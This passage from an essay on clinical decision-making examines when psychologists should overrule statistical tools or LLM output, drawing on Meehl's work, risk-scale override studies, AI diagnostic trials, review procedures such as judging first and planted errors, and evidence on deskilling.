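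Some of these findings from medicine probably apply to psychologists. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study read written cases and fluent suggestions from an LLM, much as a psychologist does when she asks an LLM about a diagnosis. The eye-movement findings are less likely to apply, because looking for a tumour is unlike following a conversation. Chanda and colleagues' 64 percent figures are also poor estimates for psychologists, who might reject more good advice if they distrust AI, or accept more bad advice if they know less about the question than dermatologists know about skin disease.

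Reliance is also hard to measure in psychology because both measures require knowing which answer was right. Researchers can know this for a misread T score or an exam question with a published key, but a case formulation may have several defensible versions. If a psychologist prefers her own formulation to an LLM's, researchers can't classify the decision as good self-reliance or under-reliance without first establishing what explains the client's difficulties.

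## When overruling the tool improves the decision

Predictions are easier to score than case formulations because researchers can wait to see whether a client drops out of treatment or a released prisoner reoffends, and then compare the professional's forecast with the tool's. They have done this for more than 70 years, and in many prediction tasks a simple statistical rule has matched or beaten the clinicians. These results are the most serious objection to making the psychologist the final decision-maker, because a psychologist who is free to overrule such a rule may make decisions worse.

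### Clinical judgment against statistical rules

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, started the debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked how best to combine information about a person once someone has collected it. In the clinical method, a professional reaches a conclusion by thinking the information over, perhaps with colleagues. In the statistical or mechanical method, a formula combines the information the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the clinicians did better in only one.

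In *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, Grove and Lloyd consider Meehl's distinction between gathering data and combining them crucial. A psychologist may be the only person who can notice that a client is hostile or confused, and she can enter that observation into a formula as a rating. The evidence for formulas concerns how she combines the facts afterwards, so it is not evidence against interviewing or observing people.

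Later evidence mostly agrees with Meehl's. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) counted 136 comparisons and concluded that the mechanical method was "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put the mechanical method's average advantage at about 10 percent. Mechanical prediction was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6 to 16 percent. Meehl put the share of studies that favoured clinicians at no more than 5 percent in the 1996 preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

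The pattern held for experienced and inexperienced clinicians. Clinicians also did relatively worse when they had interview data, which is a problem for psychologists, who rely heavily on interviews. One possible reason is that interviews supply many vivid details that have little to do with the outcome.

Another meta-analysis, published in 2006, covered only mental health practitioners. Across 67 studies from 56 years of research, it found statistical methods somewhat more accurate than practitioners overall, and 13 percent more accurate in the most stringent set of studies. The gap varied with what the practitioners were predicting, how much information they had, where the data came from and the type of formula.

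Even simple formulas have the advantage of being consistent. A clinician may give a client's drinking a lot of weight on Monday and less on Thursday. Researchers have shown how much this matters by fitting an equation to a clinician's past judgments and then using it in her place. The equation uses no information she lacks, yet it often predicts better than she does because it applies her usual weights the same way every time.

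Critics of this literature point out that many studies asked clinicians for forecasts they would not normally make, while the formula had been fitted to exactly that outcome. Some of the meta-analyses also did not correct for measurement error and other flaws in the original studies, so their conclusions about where clinicians do better or worse may be wrong. And in a large share of the studies, neither method was clearly better. These objections are fair, but they mostly reduce the size of the formula's advantage. Even if the two methods are equally accurate, a clinician has no general reason to think she is right when she disagrees with the formula.

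### The broken leg

Meehl thought that professionals should sometimes overrule the formula. In his best-known example, an equation gives a 90 percent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. A sensible person who then learns that the professor has just broken his leg would discard that estimate. The equation can be sound and still omit broken legs, because they are too rare for its developers to have included them.

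The example works because the fact is certain, the formula has not taken it into account, and it almost settles the outcome. Psychologists sometimes have such a fact. If a tool predicts that a client will complete a 20-session treatment but she says she is emigrating next month, the psychologist should ignore the prediction. The psychologist should also overrule a suicide risk tool that does not flag a man who has just described his plan to kill himself that evening.

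Most facts that tempt clinicians to overrule the tool are weaker reasons than a broken leg, which reliably keeps someone from going out for the evening. A client may seem determined this time, have a new partner, or have shown real insight in the last session. These things may be true and may even help, but few change the outcome nearly as reliably.

Clinicians find too many broken-leg exceptions partly because every client is unusual in some way. A psychologist who has spent six hours with a man knows dozens of facts that are not in the formula, and at least one will look like a reason to expect a different result. She may also count the same thing twice, for example by raising a man's risk rating because he seems impulsive when the scale has already given him points for a long record of impulsive offences. She seldom finds out how her exceptions turned out, so the ones she remembers may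 be the ones that happened to work.

### A test for overrides

Overrides improve accuracy only if the professional is right more often than the tool in the cases where she overrides it. Her overall accuracy and the tool's do not matter for this purpose.

In an invented example, a tool makes 200 yes-or-no predictions and gets 150 right. A psychologist overrides 40 of them and is right in 14. Because there are only two possible answers, the tool was right in the other 26, so her overrides reduce the number of correct predictions from 150 to 138. A colleague who reviews the same 200 predictions overrides only 10 and is right in 7 and wrong in 3, which raises the number to 154.

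| | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Right out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| First psychologist | 40 | 14 | 26 | 138 |
| Colleague | 10 | 7 | 3 | 154 |

As a formula:

Right after overrides = right without overrides + errors corrected − errors introduced

With two possible answers, the break-even point is therefore half. The tool is wrong in a quarter of all cases, so if the first psychologist had picked 40 predictions at random to reverse, she would have been right in about 10. She was right in 14, so she can tell to some extent where the tool goes wrong, but her reversals still introduced more errors than they corrected.

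The more accurate the tool, the stronger the psychologist's reason for overruling it needs to be. This tool is right three times for every time it is wrong, so a fact makes an error more likely than not only if it is more than three times as common among the tool's errors as among its correct predictions. If the tool were right in 95 percent of cases, the fact would have to be more than 19 times as common. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but a good feeling about the last session probably doesn't.

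A clinic could apply the test to its own records, but it would need a fair number of overrides. The colleague was right in 7 out of 10, but may just have been lucky, since someone who is right only half the time in the long run would do at least that well about 17 percent of the time. The first psychologist's result is harder to explain by chance, because at the same long-run rate she would get 14 or fewer out of 40 right only about 4 percent of the time.

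### What happened when assessors overrode risk scales

The best-known override studies come from prisons and probation, where psychologists and other staff estimate whether an offender will reoffend. One widely used scale, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), adds up scores for criminal history, work, substance use and other factors to give a risk level. The assessor may then change that level using professional judgment.

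*Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) compared sexual offenders with other offenders from the same large group. Among the sexual offenders, 44.1 percent committed a new offence of any kind, 12.34 percent a violent offence and 3.73 percent a sexual offence. The inventory predicted all three moderately well, with AUCs of 0.77, 0.74 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance.

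Wormith and colleagues found that allowing assessors to override the scale made its predictions worse. Assessors raised the risk level much more often than they lowered it, and predictions worsened most for sexual offenders, whose risk they raised excessively. Assessors also based some changes on characteristics unrelated to risk.

This is probably because assessors confused how serious an offence would be with how likely it was. Only about 1 in 27 of these men committed another sexual offence, so an assessor who raises the risk level whenever the original crime was disturbing will usually be wrong.

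*Utilization and Implications of the Static-99 in Practice* found the same with a different scale. The Static-99 scores sexual offenders on largely fixed facts such as age and previous offences. In that 2012 study, clinicians adjusted the rating in 30 cases when making their final judgments, and the adjusted ratings predicted worse than the originals. Thirty cases is a small sample, but the comparison is useful because the same clinicians produced both ratings.

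Some services override the tool too often for overrides to count as exceptions. MHS's *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* cites one study in which assessors overrode the scale for 74 percent of sexual offenders and 41 percent of others. If staff replace the tool's answer three times out of four, the service has more or less returned to clinical judgment.

Orton, Hogan and Wormith's *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* discloses that Wormith received royalties from sales of the LS/CMI, which MHS publishes. Research that advises professionals not to override a scale benefits the people who sell it. The Static-99 study makes this financial interest a less likely explanation for the result, because that study concerns a different scale.

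Raising a man's risk level usually brings closer supervision or more treatment. If these stop him from offending again, the assessor's override will look like a mistake even though it helped, whichever scale is used. This could explain some of the apparent harm from upward overrides, but not why assessors relied on facts unrelated to risk.

### Rejected AI diagnoses of ear disease

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports how many times doctors accepted and rejected an AI's advice. Thirteen doctors (three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents) diagnosed 100 photographs of the ear. Three months later they saw the same photographs in a different order, this time with the AI's answer. The main diagnosis had three options: chronic infection, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither.

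The doctors' first answer differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 379 of those final diagnoses (95.9 percent) were correct. They rejected the AI's answer in the other 104, and only 33 of those final diagnoses (31.7 percent) were correct.

Doctors were right in 31.7 percent of the 104 readings where they rejected the AI's answer. They were wrong in the other 71, but the AI was not necessarily right in all of those, because there were three options and both could be wrong. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 photographs, which together with the paper's other counts implies that it was right in 64 to 69 of the 104 readings. The doctors would therefore have made at least 31 more correct diagnoses by accepting its answer every time.

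Professors and senior residents were right more often than junior residents when they rejected the AI's answer, but no group was right even half the time. Professors were right in 11 of 26 such readings, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48. Without AI, the professors were the most accurate group, at 78.7 percent against 65.0 percent for the senior residents. With AI, the professors reached 89.7 percent and the senior residents 93.8 percent. The professors probably fell behind partly because they accepted the AI's answer less often when they disagreed with it, but the comparison is uncertain because there were only three professors.

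The study's design favoured the AI. Two ear specialists had labelled every photograph, and Yi and colleagues kept only those with matching labels. This removed many of the difficult cases, where a doctor's doubts might have been most useful. The AI had also learned from photographs labelled in the same way at the same hospital, so being marked correct partly meant giving the kind of answer it had been trained to give.

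More important for psychologists, the doctors had no information that the AI lacked. They saw the same still image, usually for about three seconds, with no patient to question and no history to read, so a broken-leg case could hardly arise. The study is therefore good evidence about overrides based on a different reading of the same data, but provides little evidence about overrides based on additional facts.

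### Therapists who do not see clients getting worse

Psychotherapists have more information than a doctor looking at a photograph, but it does not seem to help them much in predicting which clients will deteriorate. *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk for treatment failure* (Hannan and colleagues, 2005) compared clinicians' predictions with those of a method that tracks clients' questionnaire scores against expected progress. Clinicians rarely identified the clients who would not benefit. According to *Do we know when our clients get worse* (Hatfield and colleagues, 2010), the therapists in that study "almost wholly failed" at the task, though therapists often confidently say they know when their clients are worse.

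Overall accuracy can hide this failure. If 8 clients in 100 get worse, a therapist who expects everyone to improve or stay the same is right about 92 of them. She may correctly believe that her predictions nearly always come true and still miss every client who needed a different approach. The override test has the same weakness when an outcome is rare, so a clinic should count missed deteriorations separately from false alarms.

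Hannan and colleagues report that formal monitoring identified 100 percent of the clients it was meant to find. This figure means little without the number of false alarms, because a method that flagged every client would also find them all. The stronger finding is that therapists' own impressions were poor at identifying clients who were getting worse. A therapist who dismisses a tool's warning only because the client seems fine to her is relying on that kind of impression.

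Lambert (2015) describes a warning system that he helped to develop from 1992 onwards. Clients fill in the Outcome Questionnaire-45, which takes about five minutes, and software compares their answers with the expected course of treatment and alerts the therapist at once. The alert is meant to give her time to solve the problem before the client leaves. It is only a prediction, and the therapist decides how to respond. She might ask the client what is going wrong, change the treatment or look at their relationship.

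### The Trier Treatment Navigator

Psychologists at an outpatient clinic in Trier, Germany, have tested the Trier Treatment Navigator, a system that recommends how to treat a patient. *Prospective Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System in Psychological Therapy* (Lutz, Deisenhofer and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of the system with 538 pairs of therapists and patients in cognitive behavioural therapy. The therapist had access to the system in 335 pairs and not in the other 203.

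The Navigator recommends whether the therapist should focus the first ten sessions on solving problems, building motivation, or a mix of the two. Later it compares the patient's progress with expected progress and, if the patient is not on track, offers the therapist tools for working out why.

When therapists followed the recommended strategy, their patients did better, with an effect size of about 0.3. If scores are normally distributed, the average patient whose therapist followed the advice did better than about 62 percent of patients whose therapists didn't. That is a small but worthwhile difference for advice that takes the therapist little time.

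Lutz and colleagues assigned access to the system at random, but therapists chose whether to follow it, so this result does not come from a randomised comparison. Therapists may have kept to the plan with straightforward patients and departed from it when something went wrong, in which case the two groups of patients would have differed anyway. To find out whether the departures did harm, a trial would have to assign some therapists to follow the recommendation and leave others free to overrule it.

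Feedback on progress had no overall effect on outcomes in the trial. It was more closely linked to better outcomes among therapists who found it useful, and therapists' attitudes and confidence also predicted patients' outcomes. This may mean that a good system fails if therapists ignore it, or that enthusiastic therapists get better results with or without it. The trial is still the closest thing psychotherapy has to a test of what happens when therapists follow a tool's advice. It gives therapists some reason to hesitate before rejecting a recommendation from a system tested in clinics like theirs.

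### When the psychologist is not disputing the prediction

The research on overrides applies when a professional thinks the tool's probability estimate is wrong. Psychologists often have other reasons not to follow the tool's advice.

The right decision depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as on the probability. If failing to call a suicidal client is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary call, a psychologist should call whenever the chance that he is suicidal is above 10 percent. Most of her calls may then be unnecessary, and she would score badly on the override test, which counts all errors equally.

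This argument is easy to misuse. The assessors in the study by Wormith and colleagues might have defended their changes as caution with dangerous men, but they changed the risk level itself, which other people then read as a probability. If an assessor wants closer supervision for a low-risk man because the possible harm is so great, she should leave the risk level alone and argue for the supervision. She should also find out where the developers set the threshold. If they set it low because missing a case is so serious, and she lowers it again for the same reason, she counts that seriousness twice.

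A client's refusal of treatment is another reason to overrule a tool, even when its prediction is accurate. A tool may correctly predict that exposure therapy, in which clients gradually face what they fear, would help a particular woman most. If she understands this and refuses, her psychologist should offer something else. Counting the override as a failure if the second treatment works less well would be a mistake, because the psychologist never claimed that it would work better.

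Missing context is a more contested reason to overrule the tool. Psychologists know things that no tool has recorded, and the broken leg example shows that such knowledge can be decisive. But clinicians in the older studies often had extra information too, and it did not generally make them more accurate than the formulas. The argument is convincing when the psychologist can name the fact and say how it affects the outcome. If the same fact keeps coming up, it is better to record it for every client and have someone test whether it improves the formula, as Meehl's distinction between gathering and combining information would suggest.

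A tool's record of accuracy also applies only to people like those its developers tested it on. A scale that works for men leaving Canadian prisons may not work for women in a community clinic, because the same score may go with a different rate of offending. Nobody knows how accurate the formula is for this new group, so a psychologist can set the score aside without claiming to predict better than it does. She doesn't know how accurate her own judgment is either, so she should make her estimate less confident rather than replace the score with another unsupported number.

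Finally, psychologists make many decisions that are not predictions, such as how to tell parents about a diagnosis, whether a report answers a doctor's question, and which explanation of a client's difficulties will be useful to the client. Predictions may inform these decisions, but the studies that Meehl and his successors collected do not show that a formula improves them, because those studies covered only judgments that could be checked against a known answer.

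The strength of the objection depends on how much of the psychologist's work is prediction. It is strong in forensic risk assessment, where prediction is a large part of the job. It is much weaker in the ADHD case, where the psychologist mainly has to establish what happened in the man's childhood and what else could explain his poor concentration.

### Why this evidence does not support an untested LLM

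The ADHD draft also differs from the tools in these studies because it comes from an LLM. The formulas in the meta-analyses took fixed inputs, weighted them in a fixed way and had a known record on cases where researchers could check the outcome. They outperformed clinicians because of these properties, so a psychologist should not defer to an LLM merely because it is also an algorithm.

A general-purpose LLM takes whatever the psychologist types, and its answer can change with the wording, as Lin found for depression ratings. Its ADHD suggestions may never have been compared with the results of full assessments. Unlike a risk scale, it can draw on broad knowledge, but its accuracy may be unknown.

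An LLM also makes a broken leg harder to recognise. With a risk scale, the psychologist can check whether the items cover the fact that worries her. The notes she gave the LLM included the man's remark about sleeping four hours a night, but the draft did not mention it. She cannot tell, even by asking the LLM, whether it ignored the remark, gave it some weight or misinterpreted it.

This does not show that psychologists are more accurate than the LLM. In the trial that Sánchez reviewed, GPT-4 alone scored well above physicians on diagnostic cases, and newer models may do better. A developer could keep the model, instructions and input format constant, test that setup on clients with known outcomes and publish the results. The evidence on statistical tools would then be a fair guide to how psychologists should treat the LLM's output, and a psychologist who overruled it on a hunch would be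 in the same position as the assessors who overrode the LS/CMI.

Until someone has done this, a psychologist using an untested LLM should begin with her own assessment and look for a specific reason to adopt the LLM's suggestion, such as a symptom in the file that she had overlooked. If a tool has performed well on people like her client, she should instead begin with its estimate and look for a specific reason to depart from it. Rejecting an untested LLM's unsupported ADHD diagnosis is hardly an override in Meehl's sense, because there was no established prediction to overrule.

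### Questions to ask before an override

Before departing from a tool's output, a psychologist can ask herself the following questions in order, because an early answer may make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Has anyone tested this tool for this outcome, on people like this client? If not, she should make her own assessment and treat the output as a suggestion.
2. Do I think the estimate is wrong, or do I accept it and want to act differently? If the client has refused the treatment, or one kind of mistake would be far worse than the other, she can leave the estimate alone and explain the decision.
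3. What do I know that the tool does not? She should be able to name a fact, and check that neither the fact nor something closely related to it is already among the inputs.
4. How often would this fact change the outcome? It helps to imagine 20 clients with the same score and the same fact. If she would not expect the tool to be wrong about more than 10 of them, she should not change a yes-or-no prediction on grounds of accuracy.
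5. Would I accept equally good evidence in the other direction? An assessor who raises risk levels readily and almost never lowers them is probably responding to something other than risk.
6. Can I find out more first? A phone call, another questionnaire or a conversation with a relative may settle the matter before she has to choose between her judgment and the tool's.
7. How have my earlier overrides turned out? She can answer this only if she has recorded them with her reasons and followed up the clients.

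Overruling the tool is fairly easy to justify when a system labels a teenager "low risk" because he said nothing directly about self-harm, but his psychologist knows he has harmed himself before. Earlier self-harm is a well-established sign of higher risk, and the system did not take it into account because it based its label only on his statements. The psychologist can also talk to him today. The label may still be correct, as most "low risk" labels are, but she would be right to set it aside until she has asked him about self-harm.

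## Review procedures that help, and keeping the skill to review

To decide whether to overrule a tool, a psychologist needs her own judgment to compare with its output. If she reads the output first, she may not form an independent one. Researchers can measure the effects of changing this order, what appears beside the output, whether a warning interrupts her, how long she has, and whether anyone counts the errors she catches. Few existing tests involve psychologists.

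### Judging before seeing the output

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the order of judgment and AI advice with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer was correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. In one scenario, a pupil rarely volunteered answers but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the pupil's silence showed low engagement.

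Two groups saw AI recommendations, six of them right and six misleading. One of these groups recorded an answer before seeing each recommendation, and the other saw each recommendation together with the scenario. A third group worked without AI.

When the AI's advice was misleading, 53.5 percent of answers were correct in the group that judged first, against 37.3 percent in the group that saw the AI's advice first. The group that saw the advice first also adopted the whole misleading answer more often (46.8 against 25.8 percent) and did worse than the group without AI. When the advice was right, the two AI groups scored 65.2 and 66.2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who judged first were still sometimes misled, and in 10.3 percent of the misleading cases they gave up a correct answer after reading the recommendation.

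These figures give a rough idea of when the extra step is worthwhile. Judging first gained 16.2 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lost 1 point when it was right, if that loss is real at all. For a tool that is wrong in 10 percent of cases, the net gain would be:

0.10 × 16.2 − 0.90 × 1.0 ≈ 0.7 percentage points

The gain from judging first would disappear if the tool were wrong in fewer than about 6 percent of cases. A psychologist using an untested LLM therefore has a good reason to judge first. With a very accurate tool, she would need another reason, such as the seriousness of the rare errors or the wish to keep her own skill.

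In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, seeing the AI's advice first was, if anything, better than judging first. Clinicians scored 75 percent on diagnostic cases with only conventional resources, 82 percent with AI as a second opinion and 85 percent with AI as a first opinion. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87 percent, so these clinicians had little bad advice to resist, whereas half of the recommendations in Yan's experiment were wrong. If judging first really lowers scores by about 9 points when the advice is right, it would improve results overall only if the tool were wrong in at least about a third of cases. This estimate is crude because the two experiments scored different tasks.

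Yan's scenarios resemble part of a psychologist's work. The trainees had to interpret incomplete evidence about a person, choose what to do and justify it. But they picked answers from lists, had no real pupil in front of them, and were still learning their profession. An experienced psychologist would probably make a better initial judgment, though she might be more attached to it. The same experts reviewed both the answer key and the recommendations. The experiment is decent evidence that order matters when fluent advice is wrong, but psychologists should not expect a gain of 16 points.

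The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026) advises psychologists to reason independently before consulting AI "whenever feasible". It recommends building this into the way they work because training in AI literacy did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice.

Prompts to reflect after reading the output have weaker support. Yan asked the group that saw the AI first to reread each scenario and reconsider, and that group still did worse. The prompt may have helped a little, because the study had no group that saw the AI first without it. Yan's design builds on Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that forcing people to think before they accept AI advice can reduce over-reliance. But Sánchez reports that interventions aimed only at physicians' biases have had inconsistent benefits, and that gaps in knowledge contribute to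 diagnostic failure about as much as biases do. A reminder to think carefully won't fill a gap in knowledge, such as not knowing that an ADHD diagnosis requires childhood symptoms.

### What to show beside the output

Explanations have mixed effects on clinicians, and citing sources can make a wrong answer more convincing. In an assessment report, the most useful explanation is probably a link from each statement to the line in the notes or printout that supports it. Psychologists could then check sources faster, and an invented school history would have no line to link to. Links cannot reveal omissions, so the software could also list the parts of the file that the draft did not use. Whether psychologists would read such a list is unknown.

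Uncertainty is harder to display well. In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend interfaces that show a system's uncertainty and the visual basis for its cues. This is a proposal, and the right display depends on the tool. For the invented suicide-risk tool whose flags are correct 4 percent of the time, "about 4 in 100 clients with this flag" is more informative than "high risk". If an LLM adds "80 percent confident" to a diagnosis, the figure means little unless someone has checked how often its diagnoses are right when it gives that number.

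It may also matter whether the reviewer is checking a machine or a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed first readings by an AI or by another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI, so review of AI is not always laxer than review of a person. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, probably because its first readings were less accurate (80.8 percent, against 85.0 percent for the radiologists).

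### Alerts that interrupt

Even a correct risk flag helps only if the clinician notices it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of showing one in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which did not routinely ask every patient about suicide. When a patient checked in, a statistical model used diagnoses, medications, earlier visits and demographics to estimate the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2 percent or more, the software randomly assigned the visit to one of two alerts.

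The interruptive alert opened a window on the clinician's screen and left an icon in the patient's summary panel. The passive version showed only the icon, which the clinician had to hover over to see the same window. Of 7,732 visits, 596 (8 percent) reached the threshold. The 71 clinicians were mostly physicians but included five psychologists.

Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits (42 percent) with the interruptive alert and in 12 of 307 (4 percent) with the passive one. They documented an assessment in 22 percent of visits with the interruptive alert and 4 percent with the passive one. In the same clinics a year earlier, the figure for patients with similar predicted risk was 8 percent. A passive flag may therefore have almost no effect, although the comparison with the previous year was not randomised.

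Even the interruptive alert was less effective than the 42 percent figure suggests. In 58 of the 121 visits where clinicians said they would assess the risk, reviewers found no assessment in the notes. Some clinicians may have assessed the risk without recording it, but others may have agreed only to close the alert.

The trial was too small to show whether either alert prevents suicide attempts. Walsh and colleagues found no recorded attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group in the 30 days after the visits. But the patients' average predicted risk was a little over 3 percent, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Either the model greatly overestimated risk in these clinics, or the medical records missed attempts. If the model overestimated risk, clinicians would soon have good reason to ignore the alert.

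Interruptions also lose their effect when there are too many, which is known as alert fatigue. A clinic could reserve them for serious warnings that need action during the appointment, and leave the rest in the panel. If it does, it should not count those as reviewed.

### Twenty errors in 2,000 notes

An alert at least shows the clinician where to look. A psychologist who reviews drafts from an AI scribe doesn't have that help, and most of what she reads is fine.

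Suppose two psychologists share a clinic and together sign 2,000 AI-drafted notes a year, of which 1 percent, or 20, are seriously wrong. If they catch half, the other 10 go into clients' records. Each psychologist reads about 99 sound notes for every bad one and comes across a serious error about once every five weeks, so learned carelessness can easily develop.

The psychologists also cannot tell what share of the errors they catch. At the end of the year they know only about the 10 they corrected, which could be all the errors in the drafts or 10 out of 50.

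Spending more time reviewing each note should help, but it uses up the time the AI scribe saves. Some US psychologists report saving 3.89 hours a week, or about 187 hours over 48 working weeks. If a psychologist reviews 1,000 notes in that time, three minutes a note takes 50 of those hours. Ten minutes a note takes 167, which leaves her about 20. She could instead check statements about risk, medication, diagnosis and test scores against the source in every note and read the rest more quickly. The clinic would then need to know what the quicker reading misses.

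### Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

A clinic can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Someone other than the reviewer changes a few drafts, for example by removing a remark about self-harm or swapping a percentile for a T score, and records each change. The reviewer knows planted errors exist but not where they are. Airports do the same by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

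Catch rate = planted errors found ÷ planted errors

If the clinic plants 40 errors in a year and the psychologists find 20, their catch rate is 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 34 to 66 percent. If the clinic planted only 10 errors and they found 5, the interval would be about 19 to 81 percent, which is too wide to be much use.

Planting 40 errors would triple the number of seriously wrong notes, from 20 to 60. Reviewers who meet errors more often may look harder, so the measured rate could be better than the clinic's normal one. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, including omissions, because obvious mistakes would make all reviewers seem more accurate than they are. Most importantly, no planted error may reach a client's record. The safest way to prevent this is to use copies of old cases and keep the exercise outside the live record system, though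 reviewers may then realise that they are being tested.

Random audits measure how many errors psychologists miss when they review notes. A colleague draws signed notes at random and compares them with the recording, if the client has agreed to this use, or with the psychologist's own notes. This is inefficient when errors are rare. If 10 of the 2,000 signed notes are seriously wrong, an audit of 200 would find one on average, and about a third of such audits would find none. A clinic that finds no errors in 200 notes can only rule out an error rate above roughly 1.5 percent, which still allows for 30 bad notes a year.

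Planted errors give a better estimate of the catch rate than audits do, but audits can reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant. Clinics should also keep the original AI drafts, because without them an auditor can't tell whether the tool made few errors or the psychologist corrected many. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a clinical guide, recommends continuing audits of accuracy, changes in performance over time and fairness to different groups. It also recommends that clinicians document how AI influenced their decisions. The recommendations are sensible, but the guide does not report a test of them.

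### Do clinicians lose the skill?

Even a good review procedure depends on a reviewer who can recognize a correct output. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that people stop practicing because a tool does the work. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied Polish specialists in colonoscopy, the inspection of the bowel with a camera. Each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. Their clinics introduced an AI that marks possible adenomas, which are precancerous growths, and the doctors had it on some days but not on others.

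In the three months before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent in the colonoscopies they did without it. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this 6-point drop.

Critics doubt that the AI caused all of the decline. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that someone with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits. Another expert, Allan Tucker, notes that the endoscopy department went through major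 changes midway through the study. In a published reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, the researchers describe their work as "hypothesis-generating".

Van de Sande and colleagues offer a different interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, perhaps to something more useful. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is unavailable or wrong. A psychologist who no longer writes up test scores by hand may spend the time talking to the client's family, which would be worthwhile as long as she can still recognise a wrong score.

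A larger study found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before the AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after the AI was removed was no better or worse than before they used it.

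The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI was gone, so the effect may be real but temporary. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors is also wide enough to include a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

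There seems to be no comparable study of psychologists, though the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy lists deskilling among the risks in practice, supervision, training and research. A psychologist's skills differ from those of a doctor watching a screen for polyps, so a 2018 study of accountants, which Scientific American also describes, may be a closer comparison. The accountants had used an automated system for more than a decade, and when it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A psychologist who lets AI write every formulation for ten years could plausibly have the same trouble. She would also lose a chance to think, because clinicians often notice while writing up a session that something does not fit.

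### Trainees who never learn it

Relying on AI may make an experienced psychologist's skills rusty, and may keep a trainee who starts out with it from ever acquiring them. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied this problem in a randomised trial with 52 software engineers. All completed a basic coding task, half with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Scientific American. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs.

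The trial covered one task, and the preprint had not been peer reviewed when the magazine described it. Still, the result conflicts with the commercial interest of the company that reported it. It is also consistent with the Norwegian study, in which AI helped inexperienced doctors find more polyps, but they showed no clear improvement once the AI was removed.

In psychology, the damage would mostly be omissions that reviewers fail to notice. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy points out that a psychologist cannot see that something is missing if she cannot name it. A trainee who has taken many developmental histories will notice that the ADHD draft has no reliable account of childhood, but one who has only edited AI reports may think the draft is complete.

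Yan's follow-up provides slight evidence that judging first might also protect learning. Two weeks later, the trainees answered six new scenarios without AI. Those who had judged first got 47.2 percent right, compared with 40.8 percent for those who had seen the AI first and 45.2 percent for those who had never had AI. The differences were not significant, and the trainees had practiced on only 12 scenarios.

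### Keeping the skill in practice

The usual proposal is to work without AI at regular intervals. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the system switched off. In a letter printed beside theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend the same for trainees, along with structured competence assessments. None of them reports a trial of these measures. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

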